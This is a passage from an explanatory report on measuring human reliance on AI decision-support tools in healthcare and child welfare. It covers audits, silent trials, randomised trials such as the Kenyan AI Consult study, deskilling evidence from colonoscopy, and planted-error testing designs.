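The first centre has a good app and attentive advisers. At the second, the app is worse, advisers let nearly all its mistakes through, and 40 of their 50 overrides rejected a right answer. The 68% is a rough estimate because it depends on two wrong answers in the sample. The true figure could plausibly be from about 37% to 95%, but even 37% is far above the second centre's rate.

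The second centre's advisers may have missed the mistakes in the sample because they were careless, because they lacked the knowledge to spot them, or because they had reached the same wrong diagnoses themselves. The other measures can help distinguish between these explanations. If the advisers accept most answers within three seconds and never open the reference photographs, they are probably not checking. If they spend two minutes on each plant and still miss the mistakes, they need better evidence or more training.

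The audit of the 16 Kenyan clinics also applied expert judgment to records. Reviewers identified harmful recommendations that had reached the final notes, which a log of acceptances could not have distinguished from good advice. They also looked for benefits, and found that an existing risk had been fully mitigated in 118 of the 1,469 encounters. Counting only harmful advice would have made the tool look worse than it was. The records do not show whether a clinician copied the harmful advice or had already made the same decision, but an observer in the room might have been able to tell.

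### A fault that showed staff the wrong scores

It is hard to tell from ordinary records whether people follow a tool. In Allegheny County, for example, child welfare call screeners will investigate families with high risk scores more often even if they ignore the score, because they and the model use the same family history. A correlation between scores and decisions is therefore weak evidence that screeners rely on the score.

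A software fault provided better evidence. After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. The screeners saw those scores without knowing about the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the displayed scores with the scores the model should have produced. Its data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

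The fault changed the number on the screen but not the phone call or the family's records. The researchers could therefore compare families with similar displayed scores but different correct ones. If screeners had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups equally often. Researchers call such an accident a natural experiment. Introducing these errors deliberately would have been unethical, because a child's safety might have depended on the decision.

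| What the screen showed | What the correct score would have been | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| A flag that requires a supervisor's approval to dismiss the call | Any | 66% |
| The same flag | Too low for a flag | 57% |
| A score from 11 to 15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| A score from 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

Screeners were less likely to follow the flag when it was wrong. The 66% includes the wrongly flagged calls, so the difference between right and wrong flags was larger than nine percentage points. Screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they investigated families with overstated scores about as often as families with correct ones, so the errors they missed could have led to needless investigations.

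The correct score is only the model's estimate and may also be wrong, so De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at what happened after the investigations. Among investigated families with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the screeners' judgment, although nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families the screeners dismissed.

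This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised experiment because the fault did not affect cases at random. It replaced real information with zeros, so it understated risk most for families with a long history, which screeners could read in the county's database. They might have missed a subtler error. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether newer staff would do as well.

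The study's before-and-after comparison is harder to interpret. Before the tool arrived, screeners investigated 58% of the families who would have qualified for a flag. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. The researchers attribute the increase to the tool. But with the tool in use, screeners investigated these high-risk families at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, so following the displayed score cannot explain the whole increase. The tool may have made screeners more attentive to family history in general, or something else may have changed.

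### What users say about their own reliance

In Allegheny County, a screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, then let it change one. An interview alone would not have revealed this, but the researcher's presence may have drawn the screener's attention to the score.

The Beijing knee-scan study allows a more direct comparison between reported and measured behaviour. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed thought the AI had misled them, yet the 40 clinicians in the study averaged more than three cases each in which its wrong advice seemed to turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. The published totals do not link each clinician's results to their interview, but it is unlikely that all 20 were right.

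Users can misreport how often they override a tool without being dishonest. Someone who sees the tool's advice before forming a judgement has no separate answer to compare with the final one, and a persuasive wrong answer feels like their own conclusion. Users may also want to appear careful, or worry that managers will hold their overrides against them. To test how well users know their own habits, an investigator can ask each one to estimate how often they overrode the tool last month, then check the log. If a user claims to have overridden one recommendation in five and the log shows one in 50, that user's other estimates deserve caution too.

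Interviews are better evidence of why people do something than of how often they do it. Thai nurses could explain in interviews why they discouraged patients from taking part, but a log would not have contained those reasons.

### Whether doctors lose skill when they use AI

Using a tool for months may also change how well people work without it, which matters when the tool breaks down or misses something. Bainbridge raised this concern about industrial operators in 1983. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

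*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI on some days in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the estimate.

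The workload rose at the same time, from a total of 795 examinations to 1,382. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors in a hurry may find fewer adenomas, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The new patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, since the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

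Rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by one closer to the average. That could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it explains less well why they fell at all four.

Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Trials had led them to expect a substantial increase. Heavier workloads, different patients or a general decline in the doctors' vigilance could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues add that if AI weakens doctors' unaided work, trials that compare the same doctors with and without it may exaggerate its benefit.

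"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word, because the doctors may have paid less attention rather than lost an ability. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect reduced attention too, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully could recover faster than one who has forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

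In a reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors may practise detection less and attend more to other parts of the examination, and that this shift becomes unsafe if hospitals do not preserve the skills needed when the AI fails. The study did not measure whether those other parts improved. Its researchers responded that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

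Two later publications found no loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

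| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Change in unaided detection |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | On days between AI days, for about three months | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Japan | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |
| Norway, experienced doctors | After the AI was gone | 28.3% before, 27.2% after (not significant) |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | After the AI was gone | 31.9% before, 36.3% after (not significant) |

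Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. The Japanese result does not fit this explanation well, because those doctors' unaided detection held up while they were still using AI in other rooms. However, the Japanese study covered a single centre, its team included developers of the AI, and three years of practice could have hidden a small loss.

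The Norwegian study does not rule out a loss of skill either, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. It is reasonable for a hospital to monitor loss of skill, but the Polish figures do not establish how large the loss is or that AI caused it.

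van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular sessions without AI and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. The numbers have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital needs about 800 unaided examinations before the change and 800 after it, so it will usually have to combine the results of many doctors.

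## Testing the tool in live service

Observation and usage records show how people use a tool, but not whether it benefits anyone. An investigator can find that out by running three tests on live cases, in an order that separates the model's contribution to the result from the users'.

| Test | What users see | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nothing, because the tool only stores its answers | Model faults on this workplace's own cases | What users would do with the answers |
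| Expert audit of advice | The tool's advice, as usual | What users did with good and bad advice | What they would have done without it |
| Randomised roll-out | Advice for some users and none for others | The tool's effect on results | Which step produced the effect |

If a rollout shows no benefit and nobody ran the earlier tests, the owner can't tell whether the model performed poorly or the users ignored it.

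### Silent running

Developers usually test a model on past cases that have been selected and cleaned. During silent running, they test it on live cases as they arrive. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. Its AUC, which measures how well it tells blocked kidneys from unblocked ones, was 0.90 on the original data. On live cases it was 0.50, the same as guessing, but doctors never saw these predictions. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of live cases.

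Silent running can also expose a mistake in how developers chose their test cases. *DEPLOYR* (2023) gives the example of excluding patients for reasons known only after the model makes its prediction. A developer might leave out everyone who went home within a day, although nobody knows on arrival who that will be.

The stored answers also provide the baseline for measuring reliance later, since they show how often users agree with the tool without seeing it.

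The tool's performance may still change when it goes live, because people enter different information when a tool responds to them. Penda's clinicians, for example, wrote longer notes when AI Consult commented on them.

Hiding the tool's answers can also put patients at risk. In Penda's 2025 study, the tool ran silently for half of the clinicians. Korom and colleagues report that a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing one of these clinicians. The tool had raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Nobody can know whether the clinician would have acted on them. Before a silent run, an organisation should decide whether someone will review the most serious hidden alerts the same day, and when that person should step in.

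Healthcare has no formal guidance on such questions, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that Associate Professor McCradden, who leads a project to write this guidance, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

### An audit of harmful and helpful advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the Kenyan audit mentioned earlier, which examined advice that users did see from the first version of AI Consult. For each of 1,469 visits between July and September 2024, trained physicians compared the notes the clinician wrote before consulting the tool, the tool's reply and the final notes.

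| Advice | Visits | Reached or improved the final record | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively harmful | 115 | 67 (25 fully, 42 partly) | 48 |
| Helpful, where the clinician's own notes contained a risk | 480 | 118 (67 fully, 51 partly) | 362 |

Clinicians thus appear to have followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 25% of the helpful advice. The paper reports 22% for the helpful advice, apparently because its total includes 58 visits in which the tool offered no useful guidance on the risk.

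The comparison is less alarming than it looks. The researchers re-examined the harmful advice rated as a major concern and found that many of the ratings were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Such advice reaches the record if the clinician changes nothing, whereas helpful advice reaches it only if the clinician makes a change. A clinician who never read the tool's replies would therefore seem to follow all of this kind of harmful advice and none of the helpful advice. An auditor should count mistakes the tool introduced separately from mistakes it failed to correct.

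The severity ratings also depended on who gave them, since one evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. The 362 visits in which clinicians kept a risky plan despite useful advice are firmer evidence of a problem, although the clinicians may have had reasons that the notes don't record.

### Why safety reports had shown no active harm

Two earlier checks of AI Consult had found nothing unsafe. In the first, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 uses of the original version, 99 of which had enough information to assess. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, as in the later audit, the chance of finding none in those 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups must have used different standards or looked at different kinds of advice. The team could have found no major concerns by chance, because at the audit's rate of 2.5%, a sample of 99 would contain none about 8% of the time.

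The second check used patient safety reports from the 2025 study of the redesigned tool. Staff filed 12 in ten weeks, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk. In three cases it failed to suggest a safer alternative, and in one of these a patient in early pregnancy received an unsuitable medicine.

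Like the reports in MAUDE, these cover only problems that someone noticed. If a clinician prescribes a needless antibiotic on the tool's advice and the patient recovers, probably nobody will file a report. The audit examined the advice itself, so it could find bad recommendations even if nobody had complained.

The two versions of the tool also differed, so the audit's rate may not apply to the redesigned one. But even at a tenth of that rate, harmful advice would have reached the record in about 94 of the 20,589 visits with the redesigned tool, and the seven reports could easily have included none of those cases.

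### The randomised trial of AI Consult

Audits and reports cannot show whether patients do better with the tool than without it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this in a trial published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinicians to use the redesigned AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

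The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each event. Neither the researchers nor the panel knew which clinicians had the tool.

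Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The interval includes 1, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

The raw percentages slightly favour working without the tool, while the adjusted estimate favours the tool, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 585 of 675 patients saw a clinician without the tool, and at another, 1,088 of 1,489 saw a clinician with it. The invented figures below show how uneven spread can reverse a comparison.

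| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 28 of 1,400 (2.0%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures were common. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide. The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

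Clinicians with the tool wrote better records. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

Several features of the trial could have hidden part of a real benefit. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could share what they learned. A configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. The trial also began in largely the same clinics four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have already learned from AI Consult.

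### What the red alerts reveal about neglect

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

Clinicians completely disregarded only 232 alerts of any quality, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses they had followed some of the advice. At most 82 of the 232 were alerts that the panel had not rated as good, so clinicians completely disregarded between 150 and 232 of the 918 good alerts (16% to 25%).

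Clinicians still often neglected correct advice. Even if the 716 included every doubtful alert and every fully followed one, that would leave 439 good alerts, nearly half, to which clinicians responded incompletely and, in the panel's view, without justification. However, the panel worked from the records and may not have known that a patient refused a test or couldn't afford a medicine. A clinician who followed part of an alert may also have acted on the part that mattered most.

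These figures don't show that neglect of the alerts caused the disappointing result for patients. The trial had no group in which clinicians followed every good alert, so nobody knows how much better, if at all, their patients would have done. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had coached and ranked clinicians in the 2025 study. A trial with three groups (no tool, the tool alone, and the tool with coaching) could test whether greater uptake helps patients.

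### How much a trial of this size can detect

Finding no harm in a small sample is weak evidence of safety. By the same calculation as for replays, the true rate of harm could still be about 1% after 300 cases without harm, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, when there is no harm in *n* cases, the rate could be as high as 3/*n*. The Kenyan audit found no bad outcomes among the 67 patients whose records contained harmful advice, but the true rate among such patients could still be as high as about 4%.

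Detecting a difference in rare events takes far more patients. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Patients who share a clinician also provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients, because one clinician's habits affect all of them. The usual correction is:

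effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of patients, *m* is the average number per clinician, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of patients who share a clinician. The trial analysed 9,347 patients, about 91 for each of its 103 clinicians. If *ρ* is 0.01, a figure chosen for illustration, the divisor is 1.9 and the 9,347 patients count as about 4,900 independent patients.

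A trial with 4,900 independent patients has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, the effect the researchers planned for, but only about a 25% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Enrolling more patients per clinician would bring diminishing gains. With 103 clinicians and a correlation of 0.01, the effective number of independent patients can never exceed 10,300, however many each clinician sees, so a larger trial would need more clinicians.

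The trial's published interval already allows for this clustering. A manager who analyses a local roll-out as if every patient were independent will get an interval that is too narrow, and may credit the tool with results that came from one careful clinician.

### Better records without better care in Nigeria

The reviewers who found better diagnoses and treatment plans in Kenya saw only the written records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared record review with the judgement of doctors who had met the patients. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients, drafted a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the draft and revised plans without being told which was which. The study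 covered 660 visits, but a software error left only about 450 with properly blinded ratings.

The health workers changed prescriptions in 54% of visits, and after 95% of visits they said the tool had helped them provide better care. Physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. The rate was 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that was not statistically significant.

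For 59 selected patients, academic doctors also reviewed the written notes. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. The physicians who had met those patients saw no significant improvement. This suggests that a tool can improve the written record more than the care itself. However, the academic doctors had more training, and much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, so the academic doctors may have recognised benefits that the physicians overlooked.

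Laboratory tests gave little sign of better diagnosis. After feedback, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. They also removed 31 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. In that case, the model had correctly advised confirming a positive result before giving treatment, but the health worker made a use error by deleting the test and keeping the drug.

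The health workers had trouble telling good advice from bad. They followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and about 34% of those that would have moved it further away. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, and another language model classified the recommendations. Even so, the small gap suggests that human review filtered out little of the unhelpful advice.

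### A test for copied notes

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot in China that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The trial had 2,069 participants and 111 specialists at two hospitals. In two of the three groups, the specialist received a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations took 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes when they had not used it.

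The researchers worried that specialists might copy the chatbot's conclusions into their notes, so they tested whether a classifier could tell which notes were about patients who had used the chatbot. It did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

The classifier result is good evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence against over-reliance. Suppose the chatbot is wrong about 5% of patients and specialists accept all of those mistakes. The other 95% of the notes could look the same as they would have without it, leaving the classifier very little to detect. The specialists' diagnoses agreed with the chatbot's in about two-thirds of cases, and most of the remaining notes were blank, so the agreement rate doesn't show whether specialists over-relied on it either. A stronger test would collect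 the cases where the chatbot was wrong and check whether specialists who saw its report made the same mistake more often than those who did not.

### A large trial with a clearer benefit

A randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening, with about 106,000 women, had more encouraging results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer.

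Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The number of these cancers matters because a programme can raise its detection rate by finding harmless tumours. If screening finds 74 of 100 cancers and then also finds 33 that would never have caused symptoms, its detection rate rises from 74% to 80% without preventing any later diagnoses. The trial therefore shows better detection and less work, but doesn't yet show that fewer women die with AI screening.

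This trial had about 11 times as many participants as the Kenyan trial, and it measured an outcome much closer to the tool's task. In the Kenyan trial, AI Consult commented on problems ranging from coughs to high blood pressure, and the researchers looked for an effect on whether patients recovered.

### Why over-reliance may not show up in outcomes

In laboratory experiments, including some on mammograms, people often accept wrong advice. Yet the Swedish programme improved, and the Kenyan patients were not measurably harmed. These findings are compatible because an outcome trial measures the sum of the tool's good and bad effects.

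Suppose that in 1,000 visits a tool's wrong advice leads clinicians to get 10 decisions wrong that they would have got right, while its correct advice prevents 30 wrong decisions. If one wrong decision in 20 leads to treatment failure, over-reliance causes half a failure and the correct advice prevents one and a half, a net reduction of one failure per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 19, even without clustering. Even then, only an audit could identify the 10 patients who received worse decisions.

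Wrong advice is also rarer in service than in many planted-error experiments. The Kenyan panel rated only 4.2% of red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate. Many wrong decisions do no lasting damage. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's account that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves. A pharmacist may also catch a bad prescription. Some harms take longer than 14 days to appear.

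An unchanged average therefore doesn't prove that users handle wrong advice well. A high rate of over-reliance in a laboratory also doesn't prove that a tool does more harm than good.

### Planted errors and safer substitutes

An investigator could measure over-reliance directly by planting wrong advice in live work, but in a clinic this would put patients at risk. Asking them for consent would reduce the deception but not the danger, and a promise to correct the mistake afterwards fails if whoever is meant to correct it gets called away.

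One safer design separates the decision from the treatment. In the Nigerian study, health workers examined real patients but, for ethical reasons, did not diagnose or treat them, and a physician took over their care. Abaluck and colleagues planted no errors, but the same arrangement would allow it. This design requires a second clinician for every patient, and people may take less care when their decisions don't affect the patient's treatment.

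An investigator can also use old cases with known outcomes. A silent run produces a list of the tool's mistakes, which the investigator can mix with correct answers from the tool and show to users in a practice session. The errors are then as plausible as those users will meet at work. A practice session can't fully reproduce a busy shift, so it helps to hold some at the end of one.

Airports test screeners during their shifts with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Screeners learn afterwards which images were inserted. A hospital could similarly place an old scan with a known cancer in a radiologist's queue, without the AI's usual flag, and remove it before anyone contacts a patient. No current patient depends on that scan, but reading it takes time away from patients who are waiting, so the hospital should add very few.

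Staff should know that test cases will appear, but not when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, staff will have a reason to hunt for the test cases, and the test will no longer measure how they normally work.
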